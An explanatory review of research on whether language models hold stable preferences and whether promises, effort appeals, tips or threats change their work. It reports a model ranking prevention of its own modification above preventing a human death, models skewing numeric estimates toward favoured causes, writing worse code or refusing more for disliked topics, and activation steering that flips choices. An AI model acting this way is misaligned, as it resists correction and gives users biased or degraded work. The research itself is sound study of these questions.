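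A model can give different rankings without having different values. When ranking the 50 cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two rankings that it used 41% of the time, and 41st in its main ranking. Population is a matter of fact, so this difference reflects confusion about Denver rather than a preference. A model could be similarly unsure whether a vaguely described task is easy or hard, and so choose it only some of the time.

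Chawla and colleagues didn't test choices between tasks, and they acknowledge having no independent evidence for the rankings they inferred. But if task preferences work this way, an average would be a poor guide to any one answer. For example, a prompt written to suit the ranking a model uses 60% of the time would suit the model less well the other 40%.

### Preferences and personas

To see how preferences change with the persona, Gilg and colleagues looked at the internal activity of two models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. A network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers took these numbers, x, from the end of each task description and fitted a linear probe, which predicts the task's utility with a weighted sum:

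predicted utility = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

The probe's weights, w, and constant, b, were fitted on 4,000 tasks whose utilities had already been estimated from pairwise choices. On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the utilities for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 when the probe predicted utilities for a topic missing from its training data, such as maths. A similar probe that used a separate program's representation of the task's text did worse, so the models' activations seem to contain more than a description of the task.

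The researchers then compared harmful and harmless versions of 500 tasks. For the default assistant, the probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower on average than the harmless ones. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful versions 1.15 points higher, even though it was trained only on the assistant's choices. The probe that used the separate program still scored them lower. Gemma therefore seems to reuse part of the assistant's internal representation of preference when it plays a character with different preferences.

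The overlap is only partial. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's. The probe's predictions for the evil character correlated positively with that character's actual utilities, at 0.24, but explained only about 6% of their variation.

To test whether this activity affects choices, Gilg and colleagues changed it directly. They added a scaled copy of the probe's weights to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other, a technique called steering. When the copy was scaled to 6% of the activations' usual size, Gemma chose the task that received the addition about 99% of the time. When they reversed the direction, it chose that task about 1% of the time. Changing the activations in a random direction had no effect. Steering also worked when Gemma played six other characters, moving the average rate at which it chose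 the task from about 5% to 95%.

This is good evidence that Gemma's choices depend on something like a common scale of preference, but the result may not apply to other models. Steering had no comparable effect on Qwen. A probe fitted to Qwen's default assistant also couldn't predict the preferences of a version trained, rather than prompted, to be sadistic. Gilg and colleagues suggest that larger models may keep the preferences of different characters more separate.

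Users can change a model's preferences with a sentence, even though they normally can't change its activations directly. When Gilg and colleagues added instructions such as "you adore cheese", the models' choices changed, and the probe's scores for tasks involving cheese changed with them (a correlation of about 0.95). A prompt can therefore create a preference as well as appeal to an existing one.

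Personas don't always have such a large effect. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, used the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to offer someone else. If the other person rejects the offer, the player keeps everything, so a selfish player should offer nothing. Most models offered about half. The researchers then assigned the models 60 detailed personas, such as a 54-year-old secretary from Dallas, Georgia. Persona explained about two-thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% for each of the other six models.

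The two results are compatible because an evil character implies clear preferences, while a secretary's age and home town give a model little information about how much money to share. Asking a model to act as an experienced accountant may not change its preferences much, but giving it a role defined by likes and dislikes probably will.

Post-training also gives a model a character. Hung compared Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3, which differ only in post-training, and found a correlation of 0.05 between their rankings of the 15 outcomes. The low correlation may mean that the preferences come mostly from post-training, but it could also be due to noise, because Hermes 3 gave usable answers to only 37.1% of the questions.

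### The same choice in a different job

A model can face the same choice in a different task without taking on a different character. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. They also asked the same questions without any setting.

In one experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, sums of money, animals saved and changes to the AI itself. The overall ranking changed little between settings. The rank correlation between two settings averaged 0.96, and outcomes moved by 2.5 places on average. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. Outcomes for animals and human lives moved most, and world events such as nuclear war moved least.

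Rankings can be stable overall but unstable in detail because a moderate change can reverse close choices while leaving strong preferences in place. Suppose a setting lowers the log-odds of choosing the favoured option by 1. An option chosen 95% of the time would then be chosen 87% of the time, but one chosen 60% of the time would fall to 36%. This is a change of 174 Elo points, which is enough to reverse a gap of 100 points but not the 600-point gaps that Wang and colleagues found between models' favourite and least favourite kinds of question.

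Trhlik and colleagues also estimated exchange rates, such as the amount of money the model values as much as preventing a death. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate in the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. This ratio compares only the extremes, so it exaggerates the usual change. Two settings differed on average by a factor of 1.55, which is still large for someone who wants to rely on the exact number.

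Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models to the setting. In a school essay, it ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other settings.

Settings had a larger effect than rewording in another experiment, in which models compared 15 countries on traits such as democracy and "better vibes". Changing the setting significantly changed the choices of Llama 3.3 70B in 37% of the tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the question. Changing the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, did so in 5%, about as many as chance would produce. Researchers who check a preference only by paraphrasing the question may therefore overestimate its stability.

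Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the preferences themselves changed. A model writing a Reddit post might instead choose what it expects Reddit users to say. However, a bare question isn't neutral either, because in the experiment with 50 outcomes, only the Reddit post gave more unusual rankings. Users normally ask for help with a particular job, so preferences measured without one may not match those that appear in use.

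Cook and colleagues changed the setting more radically by disguising the dictator game as a currency trade. The trader can offer the buyer a discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full price. The payoffs are the same as in the original game, but the models' offers moved towards zero, and the two Llama 4 models offered nothing.

The models' offers also depended on their role in the game. When Mistral Small 3.1 advised a player, it recommended offering about 1% of the money. When the researchers described the same game and asked the model to take that player's role, it offered about 44%. Llama 4 Scout's offers rose by a similar amount.

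The preference for equal shares therefore depends heavily on how the game is presented, but it isn't random. Selling currency at a discount isn't sharing, even if the numbers are the same, and people also give less when the other person seems more distant. Some models may never have had a preference for fairness. They often referred to research on such games in their explanations, and the disguise seems to work partly by making that research less relevant. A user who presents a dull task as a puzzle could face the same problem, because the model might respond to the puzzle in a way that doesn't suit the task.

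### Changes in training

Training a model on new documents can also change its preferences. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3 32B on invented articles and reports about people who use AI assistants. The documents described the same kinds of tasks but gave the users different motives, such as helping others or exploiting them.

The researchers then tested the models' task choices with the method of Wang and colleagues. The original model preferred tasks that helped the user over tasks that helped someone else, scoring 1.57, where zero means no preference. After reading documents about exploitative users, the model scored only 0.15, even though the documents never described the person it was helping.

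The training affected more than task choice. The model trained on text about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other versions. In a trust game, it sent $0.08 out of $10 to a person with a record of exploiting others, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much came back. The training therefore mainly reduced its trust in people rather than its general willingness to send money.

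Kumar and colleagues changed the model itself, so their results don't show that a prompt would have the same effect. The pattern of task preferences was also less clear in a second model, OLMo 3.1. But the models' beliefs about users shifted even when the exploitative documents made up only 1% of the training text. Companies regularly train new models on recent writing about AI, so a preference for helping the user could strengthen or weaken between releases without anyone intending it.

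### Which preferences have held

Some evidence also supports stable preferences. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted remained stable when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, relabelled the options or added unrelated text. Slama and colleagues found close agreement between direct rankings and pairwise choices. When Gilg and colleagues removed each of their five collections of tasks in turn, Gemma's utilities for the remaining tasks correlated with the original ones at 0.93 to 0.99. A task's place in the ranking therefore doesn't depend much on which other tasks are in the pool.

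Agreement between two methods is most convincing when the methods differ. Direct rankings and pairwise choices both have a model compare options in words, as do Hung's forced choice and self-prediction, so a mistake or habit common to both methods would also produce agreement. Tagliabue and Dung found a match between the topics two Claude models named and the letters those models chose to read. This match is less precise, but it compares words with actions.

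Preferences that change with the setting can still be called stable, just as salt's solubility is stable even though salt dissolves in water and not in oil. A model may reliably prefer one thing in a school essay and another in a Reddit post. Calling such preferences stable is reasonable if the conditions are few and predictable. But if every new prompt needs its own condition, knowing the preference won't help anyone write the next prompt.

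The table shows where the main preferences have held and where they have changed.

| Preference | Held | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks over harmful ones | With a different answer format | When the model played an evil character |
| Broad order of outcomes | In different writing jobs | When a ramp replaced a forced choice |
| Close rankings and exchange rates | Mostly, when only the wording changed | In different writing jobs |
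| Equal shares of money | With larger or smaller sums | When the game looked like currency trading |
| Helping the user over someone else | Not tested across settings | After training on documents about exploitative users |

The entries for the broad order of outcomes come from studies that used different outcomes, so they don't directly conflict. The entry for close rankings relies partly on the country comparison, which tested paraphrases on only one model.

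Aversion to tedium and liking for open questions are missing from the table, although they are among the preferences users would most want to know about. Claude Mythos Preview ranked tasks similarly when Anthropic reworded its questions, but the questions didn't vary the job the model was doing. Researchers could do so by repeating the choice between sorting words and writing metaphors, using system prompts for a coding service, a customer helpdesk and a writing assistant. If the model avoided sorting in all three, users would have a much better reason to take that preference into account.

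## Whether offering a preferred outcome improves the work

The fourth premise of the argument for prompting to a preference is that models do better or more engaged work on what they favour. The simplest way to use a preference would be to leave the task unchanged and promise the model something it ranks highly in return for good work. In the most direct test so far, such promises had no detectable effect on the writing of seven models, though a plain request to try harder did. Outcomes have had clearer effects when they were harmful or when the model could bring them about just by changing its answer.

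### A sponsor with a promise

Zhou and Ackerman ran the sponsored writing competition described earlier with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. For each model, they compared prompts that were identical except that one promised an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and the other promised one from the bottom third. GPT-5.4 mini, for instance, ranked saving 60 giant pandas near the top of its list of animals and saving one cockroach near the bottom.

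The tasks were essays, grant proposal abstracts, Chinese-to-English translations, and incident postmortems (reports on why a system failed). There were 75 pairs of texts to compare for each combination of model, task and kind of outcome, or 8,400 pairs in total.

The three judges were inexpensive models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini. The text written for the higher-ranked outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), which is consistent with an even split. The higher-ranked outcome had no reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

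The panel reached a decision on only 3,865 of the 8,400 pairs. About 54% of the pairs ended in a tie, 24% went to the higher-ranked outcome and 22% went to the lower-ranked one.

The zero out of 28 is less conclusive than it sounds. An average combination had about 138 decided pairs, and the researchers set a strict threshold because they were running 28 tests, so a win rate had to reach about 64% to count. The overall average is better evidence, and it makes an average win rate above 54% unlikely, though a smaller benefit remains possible.

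The preferences were mostly ordinary. The fitted utilities rose almost perfectly with the number of people or animals saved, so a higher-ranked outcome often meant more lives saved. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't produce better writing than a competition with nothing at stake.

### What did change the quality

This result would mean little if the models couldn't write any better, or if the judges couldn't recognize better writing. Zhou and Ackerman therefore ran three more comparisons with the same tasks. The table gives the win rate of the condition named first in each row.

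| Comparison | All tasks (95% interval) | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranked or lower-ranked outcome | 51.2% (48.7–53.6) | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% |
| Call for effort or none | 76.8% (71.8–81.8) | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% (57.1–65.7) | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% (35.7–45.3) | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

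In the effort comparison, both prompts promised money for healthcare at a children's hospital, and one also ended with an appeal to take the greatest care and produce the best text possible. The appeal had a reliable benefit in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model a "world-class" essayist or translator instead of a "skilled" one had a reliable benefit in 10.

The judges could therefore detect a difference when there was one. But the figures don't show how often a call for effort helps in general, because the researchers chose these tasks after finding that effort wording didn't improve scores on standard science, maths and coding tests. A call for effort is also an instruction, and post-training rewards models for following instructions, whereas a promise to save pandas doesn't tell the model to do anything differently.

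For the last comparison, the researchers chose causes that developers have probably trained models to reject, such as bioweapons research, and excluded any refusals. The remaining texts were worse than those written for a competition with no sponsor. The causes didn't come from the models' own rankings, where most outcomes weren't bad (saving one cockroach, for example, does a little good).

The policies were an exception, because some models ranked compulsory military service among their lowest options. In the 10% of pairs with the largest utility gaps, the higher-ranked outcome won 57.3% of the time. This lead came entirely from the policies, apparently because the models wrote worse texts for those they ranked low. A disliked cause may therefore lower the quality of the work, even if a favoured one doesn't raise it.

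Something similar may happen with code. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes tests in which the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote programs for different customers. With no customer mentioned, 19% of the programs had security flaws. The figure was 27.2% when the programs were for an industrial control system in Tibet, a politically sensitive subject in China.

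Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked an extreme case. The Tibet figure comes from 250 programs, of which 68 had flaws, while the usual rate would give about 48. It is also one of 121 combinations, so the true increase is probably smaller. CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code for several related subjects, but it didn't measure the model's preferences, and training on political content could explain the pattern without any preference.

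### Other explanations for the missing effect

The outcomes in each pair might have been too close in value, in which case wider gaps should have brought higher win rates. Zhou and Ackerman estimate that each additional unit of utility multiplied the odds of a win by 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. This shows no clear trend, but it doesn't rule one out. The gaps ranged from 0.3 to 4.2 units, and at the top of the interval the odds would grow by a factor of about 1.7 over that range, which would turn an even chance into 63%.

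The models may also have had too little chance to consider the promise, because the main experiment had reasoning turned off. When the researchers turned it on for the essays, the higher-ranked outcomes still brought no benefit. They didn't run this check on the other three tasks.

A third possibility is a ceiling effect, where the models were already writing as well as they could. To test this, the researchers compared texts written for high-ranked outcomes with the baseline texts from the effort comparison. Texts written after a call for effort had easily beaten that baseline, so the models had room to improve. The texts for high-ranked outcomes won only 48.6% of the time (45.7% to 51.4%). But the baseline already promised healthcare for children, which the models may also rank highly. The comparison with an unsponsored competition avoids this problem, and the win rate didn't rise with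 the utility of the promised outcome there either.

The models may also not have believed the promise, since few sponsors would save pandas in return for a good translation. This is harder to rule out. Harmful causes did change the texts in the same competition setting, and the models rarely expressed suspicion in their written reasoning, which suggests they believed the promise. But a model trained to avoid bioweapons might write a worse essay whenever the subject comes up, whether or not it believes the sponsor.

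The prompts also told the models not to mention the sponsor and to focus only on the topic. This kept the judges from learning about the promise, but a model that followed the instruction closely might have ignored the promise. The promise came before the task, while the call for effort came at the end of the prompt, after this instruction. A fairer comparison would put both in the same place.

### Whether the judges rewarded length

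The call for effort also made the texts longer, so it is unclear whether the judges preferred them for their quality or only for their length. The table shows the average change in word count for the three tasks where length changed most clearly.

| Task | Call for effort | Harmful cause | Higher-ranked outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | +17 | −15 | 0 |
| Grant abstracts | +14 | −20 | +5 |
| Postmortems | +66 | −25 | +2 |

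Small differences in length can go with large differences in win rate. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four models summarise 200 science articles from the Guardian. One of the four judges that compared the summaries, GPT-5 mini, was also on Zhou and Ackerman's panel. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although the winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than the losers. When the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the average difference fell to about one word and the longer summary won 57%. The 74% doesn't measure bias alone, because a longer summary can cover more of the article.

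Judges also differ in their preferences about length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared several model families and reports that some favoured expanded answers, while Claude slightly preferred shorter ones and GPT-4o was almost neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found very little length bias in any of 21 judges on one standard set of questions, but warns against assuming the same for other tasks.

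More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter, as Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, demonstrate. Suppose a judge's verdict depends on the quality of each text, q, and on how elaborate it is, e. Leaving position bias aside, the log-odds that text X beats text Y are

ln(P / (1 − P)) = q_X − q_Y + c(e_X − e_Y),

where c is the judge's taste for elaboration. Now add k × e to the quality of every text and subtract k from c. The two changes cancel, and every predicted verdict stays the same. If elaborate texts have an advantage of 1, it could be all quality (c = 0) or all taste (c = 1), however many verdicts the researcher collects. One way out is to show the judge the same content in a terse and an elaborate version, so that any difference in the verdicts must come from taste.

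In equal-content pairs like these, GPT-4o mini chose the elaborate answer every time. Obvious padding counted against an answer, so the bias is towards apparent substance rather than length. Xu and colleagues found this bias in several cheap judges but not in the most capable ones. Zhou and Ackerman used a panel of cheaper models, so their results may be more susceptible to it.

Some evidence suggests that the call for effort did more than add words. Zhou and Ackerman had a fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compare samples of the texts on specific points. Even adjusted for word count, the essays written with the call for effort had deeper arguments, and the postmortems had more concrete plans for action. But Gemini may favor elaborate prose, as the panel does. The translations are better evidence because the source text leaves little room for extra material, and those written with the call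 for effort still won 61.8%. So at least part of the improvement is probably real, but 76.8% may overstate it.

Length bias can't explain why the promised outcomes failed, since a judge that favored longer texts would have rewarded the promises if they had made the models write more. The largest increase was five words, in grant abstracts, where the higher-ranked outcomes also had their best win rate. Length is one measure of engagement, and by that measure the promises had little effect. A panel that mainly rewarded length could still have missed an improvement that added no words.

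### Answering questions for a good cause

Slama and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined whether a model's preferences affect its advice and refusals as well as its performance. They tested five unnamed models from two companies, using the same 72 entities as in their preference rankings.

Slama and colleagues measured models' preferences by asking which entity had the most positive impact on the world. When a simulated user asked which of two entities should receive a donation, the models' recommendations closely followed those preferences, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98. The two questions are nearly the same, so a model could answer both consistently without having a preference that affects its other work.

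The refusals are more informative, because nobody asked the models to refuse according to merit. All five refused to give donation advice more often when the entities ranked low in their preferences, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models also explained their refusals differently. For their most preferred entities, they said that the decision was a personal one in 96–99% of refusals. For their least preferred entities, this fell to 51–61%, and they more often said that they had to stay neutral. Whether users get help, and the reason they are given if they don't, may therefore depend on who would benefit.

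The researchers used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and had the user say that a correct answer would win $1,000 for a named entity. In the main set of 9,427 questions, two models tended to be more accurate when they preferred the entity more, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. These correlations measure how consistently accuracy rose with preference, but the size of the increase was small. In the model with the higher correlation, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred entity to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers.

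A third model leaned the other way (−0.24). This result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance, but it passed in a second set of 3,270 questions. The other two models showed no reliable relationship. Refusals on this task were also mixed. One model refused more often when the money would go to an entity it ranked low, and another refused more often when the money would go to an entity it ranked high.

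Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks in which models used tools such as web search. These tests compared only each model's five most and five least preferred entities, and couldn't have detected an effect as small as the one in the reading test. On the cybersecurity exercises, for example, each model made 400 attempts for its preferred entities and 400 for its least preferred. If a model succeeded 80% of the time, a difference in success rates would have to exceed about 5.5 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, even if all the attempts were independent.

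The researchers suggest that training for helpfulness may push models to do well regardless of who benefits, which would also fit the results of the writing competitions. If so, a user who mentions a worthy recipient might get slightly different advice, but probably not noticeably better work.

### Outcomes that depend on the answer itself

A good cause can have a large effect when the model can help it by changing its answer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below. Another version reversed the two. The researchers set the threshold at the model's median estimate without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet should give an estimate that favors the good cause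 half the time.

Bias here is 2 × (p − 0.5), where p is the share of estimates that favoured the good cause. It was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.8, meaning roughly 90% of its estimates did, and 0.16 for GPT-5.6, or 58%. The user had asked for the most accurate estimate, so the good cause made the answers less reliable.

This doesn't contradict the writing experiments. The model can cross a threshold by changing one number, but to win an essay competition it has to write a better essay, and knowing that pandas will benefit doesn't help it do that. The bias was also among the largest when the only consequence was that the user and a friend would have to run 200 metres naked, so the effect isn't confined to serious causes.

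An earlier, informal test on Claude 3 Opus is weak evidence about quality for a similar reason. Before each of 50 factual questions, the model read a passage claiming that longer answers would have some effect, such as raising more money for charity or causing more animal suffering. It wrote longer answers when they would help charity and shorter ones when length would harm animals. When asked for the capital of France, the model normally wrote a full sentence, but after the animal passage it wrote only "Paris".

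Here the prompt itself tells the model which way to change its answer, and a longer answer to a simple question isn't better. The experimenter also chose the causes without checking how the model ranked them. Each cause had its own long passage, and some passages were more persuasive than others. The passage about consciousness openly urged the model to write more, so its wording could have had more influence than the cause.

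The best evidence for a link between preference and effort comes from an exploratory experiment by Betley and colleagues. They told models to send a small amount of bitcoin using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. Models tended to try more often for recipients they had rated highly, with a correlation of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, chance would produce a correlation as strong as Gemini's about one time in ten. Claude and Gemini tried most often when they could pick the recipient, even though the recipients they picked were also among the assigned ones.

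No attempt could succeed, so this experiment measures persistence, not the quality of the work. The recipient is also part of the task, so a model told to send money to a group it dislikes may dislike the task itself. In the writing competitions and the reading test, the work was the same whoever benefited, so those experiments can't show whether a model does better on a task it likes or with a prompt in a style it favours. For example, a model that avoids sorting words might sort them carelessly, even if a promise to save pandas wouldn't make it more careful.

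## Self-reported motivation and motivational wording

Language models tend to do better on tasks for which they report high motivation, but this doesn't show that the motivation improves their work. Adding motivational wording to a prompt can raise a model's reported motivation without improving its answers, and offers of a tip, threats and emotional appeals rarely change average accuracy by much.

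To test whether models do better on tasks they favour, researchers need to know how much a model favours each task, and the simplest way to find out is to ask the model.

### Rating motivation

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 sub-tasks. The sub-tasks came from 264 broader tasks and included explaining code, planning a holiday and counting to a billion. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all much weaker than current models.

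Each model rated every sub-task twice, in separate sessions. The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.88 and typically differed by about 5 points, though Llama's differed by 16. Task type explained 68% of the variation in the ratings, with coding near the top and repetitive work near the bottom.

These ratings are stated preferences, so the researchers also gave the models 1,500 pairs of tasks and told them to choose one and do it. They stopped each answer once the model announced its choice. When a model chose the same task both times it saw a pair, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average than the other. The link was much stronger in some models than in others. According to the fitted curves, GPT-4o Mini had a 78% chance of choosing a task it had rated 10 points higher, while Llama had only a 55% chance.

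This seems to conflict with Eleos's finding that Claude Mythos Preview's reports only weakly predicted its choices among harmless tasks. But Nahum and colleagues included harmful and impossible tasks, which a model is likely both to rate low and to avoid. The models were also developed about two years apart.

The models then did each task in a separate session, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including effort. Overall performance is the average of the seven grades. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the motivation ratings.

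| Measure of the work | Rating before the task | Rating after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Effort | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Length of the answer | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The ratings from after the task correlate more strongly with performance, but by then the model could see its own answer and may partly have been grading it. Only the rating from before the task could help a user decide what to ask for, and its correlation of 0.33 means that it accounts for about 11% of the variation in performance. The effort grade had a correlation of 0.81 with the quality grade, so it isn't independent evidence either. The judge may have given high marks for effort to any good answer.

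### Why the correlation doesn't show that liking a task helps

If a model's motivation rating is partly a forecast of its own success, the rating would predict performance even if motivation did not affect the work.

This is a serious problem because the task set includes 169 sub-tasks that require physical action, which a chatbot can't perform, and 70 that the models should refuse on ethical or legal grounds. Together these make up as much as 18% of the set. A judge who grades how fully a model completed the task may give it a low mark for correctly refusing to help with a crime.

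A minority of such tasks is enough to produce the whole correlation. Suppose a fifth of the tasks are impossible. On average, the model rates these 30 points lower than the others, and the judge grades its answers 1.5 points lower. Suppose also that within each group the ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15 points and the grades one of 1 point, with no link between the two. Over all the tasks, the standard deviations rise to 19.2 and 1.17, and the correlation is

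(0.2 × 0.8 × 30 × 1.5) / (19.2 × 1.17) = 0.32.

This is almost the same as the 0.33 that Nahum and colleagues found, although in this example motivation has no effect on the work.

The models' own explanations also suggest that ability matters. Typical words in their explanations for the lowest ratings included "capable", "physical" and "illegal", along with "tedious". When the models rated several aspects of each task, motivation had a correlation of 0.78 with confidence in their ability and 0.93 with interest, so the motivation ratings probably reflect more than expected success. The models also gave high ratings to volunteering at an animal shelter, which they can't do.

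The length limit could also have strengthened the correlation. The researchers cut every answer off at 1,000 tokens, and a model can't count very far in that space. Long, repetitive tasks would therefore get poor completion grades, and models also rate these tasks low.

One way to separate liking from ability would be to compare models on the same tasks. For example, one could test whether GPT-4o beats other models by more than usual on tasks it rates higher than they do, relative to its usual ratings. This would control for difficulty that all the models share, but a model might still rate a task higher because it is especially good at it.

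A better test would keep the model and task the same and change only the motivation. Nahum and colleagues tried to do this by adding a short text before each task.

### Ten ways to frame a task

The researchers wrote eight texts meant to motivate the models and two meant to demotivate them. One motivating text promised a $1,000 reward for success, and one demotivating text described the task as too difficult for effort to make a difference. The table shows how adding each text to the task changed the results, averaged over the five models. With the task alone, the average rating was 75, the average performance grade was 5.41 and the average effort grade was 5.56.

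| Framing | Motivation rating | Performance | Effort | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | +9 | −0.02 | +0.02 | −1% |
| Legacy | +4 | −0.25 | −0.37 | −24% |
| Purpose | +10 | −0.07 | −0.02 | +1% |
| Encouragement | +9 | −0.07 | +0.01 | −4% |
| Guilt | +7 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −3% |
| Promised money | +7 | −0.19 | −0.14 | −3% |
| Threatened loss of money | +16 | −0.22 | −0.14 | +5% |
| Punishment | +12 | −0.54 | −0.60 | −24% |
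| Futility | −7 | −0.25 | −0.19 | −14% |
| Meaninglessness | −20 | −0.41 | −0.49 | −30% |

Both demotivating texts reliably lowered performance and effort. This is the clearest effect of wording in the study, but it may not involve motivation. The futility text ends with the claim that there is "no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do less.

All eight motivating texts raised reported motivation, but none raised average performance. The punishment text raised reported motivation by 12 points, yet it lowered performance more than telling the model that the task was meaningless did. This result would be hard to explain if reported motivation drove the quality of the work.

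Nahum and colleagues warn that averages hide differences between models. Across the 40 pairings of five models with eight motivating texts, effort rose significantly in five pairings and performance in only one, when Gemini received the competition text. Performance fell significantly in 28.

The researchers also report that a threatened loss of money did more than a promised gain in every model except Llama, much as people often care more about losing a sum than winning it. This holds for the effort grades, but on performance the threatened loss mostly just lowered grades less than the promised gain did. GPT-4o's performance grade was highest with no framing, at 5.77, and fell to 5.64 with the threatened loss and 5.48 with the promised gain. Gemini's performance was slightly lower with the loss than with the gain.

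The 1,000-token limit may have hidden some benefit of the framing. Gemini's answers averaged 761 tokens with no framing and 845 with the threatened loss, so the limit probably cut off more answers when the loss was threatened. But the limit can't explain why the punishment text lowered performance, since that text made the answers shorter.

Three of the framings also changed which tasks the models chose. When the researchers attached the $1,000 reward to one task in a pair, the models chose that task 81% of the time on average. When they called one task futile, the models chose it only 12.5% of the time. The reward made the models much more likely to choose a task, but it didn't make them do the task better. This fits the finding that outcomes models rank highly don't improve their writing.

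### Tips and threats

Offering tips to chatbots became popular after a social media post in late 2023. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) describes an early experiment in which researchers ended prompts to GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 with either an offer of $1, $10, $100 or $1,000 for a perfect response or a remark that there would be no tip. Both models are long out of date, and tests on newer ones give little reason to offer money.

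The largest of these tests comes from economists, who often pay people to do dull tasks to study effort. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight such tasks to 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks included adding numbers, counting zeros in a grid and solving small sudokus. Each model attempted each task 20 times with each prompt wording.

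The models were right 68.6% of the time when promised a bonus of $0.50 per correct answer, and 68.1% of the time when told there was no payment. Telling them that they were human participants made no difference either. Their accuracy was then 68.6% with or without the bonus.

Each of these figures comes from 3,680 attempts, so the experiment could have missed an effect of about one percentage point, but not a large one. Some tasks left little room for improvement, such as addition, which the models always got right. But they solved only 25% of the sudokus and counted the zeros correctly only 27% of the time, so a bonus that made them more careful could have raised the average.

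A model can put in more or less effort by writing more or fewer tokens before it answers, and the prompt can change how many it writes. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far when they explain the result by saying that models have no effort to adjust because each query sets off a fixed process. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026), asking models to think deeply roughly doubled their written reasoning on programming tasks without making them more successful, so extra effort doesn't always help. The economists' experiment also limited reasoning and answer combined to 2,048 tokens, which left the models little room to work longer.

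Incentives can have a clear effect when they indicate which answer will be rewarded. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), models had to label facts about people, such as occupation, using only a given text, and abstain if the text didn't contain the answer. Without an incentive, they gave an occupation that the text didn't support in 17.0% of cases. This rose to 29.3% when the prompt offered money for answering, and to 25.7% when it threatened to remove annotators with low accuracy.

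These models recognized some of the people and supplied missing details from memory. The details were usually correct, but the task was to use the text, so greater effort alone doesn't explain the models' behavior. A reward for answering discourages abstention, much as an instruction to answer would. Under the threat, GPT-5.6 Luna's abstention rate on questions about gender fell from 67.7% to 49.8%.

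*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) makes a similar distinction in experiments that place models in simulated situations such as sales, debate and sorting an inbox. Wording that only restated a goal the model already had, for example by calling it the performance metric, had almost no effect on the model's behaviour. Incentives were more effective when they changed the payoffs, as when a bargaining game subtracted a penalty. A bonus for correct sums only restates a goal, because the model is already trying to add correctly.

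Some programmers write prompts that threaten a coding agent with replacement if it fails. *Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) compared this approach with a trusting one and with no motivational text, using Claude Sonnet 4 on nine debugging problems. The table shows the average totals over five runs.

| Prompt | Steps taken | Problems found beyond those in the task |
|---|---|---|
| No motivational text | 27.6 | 38.6 |
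| Threats | 30.8 | 42.4 |
| Trust | 48.0 | 48.2 |

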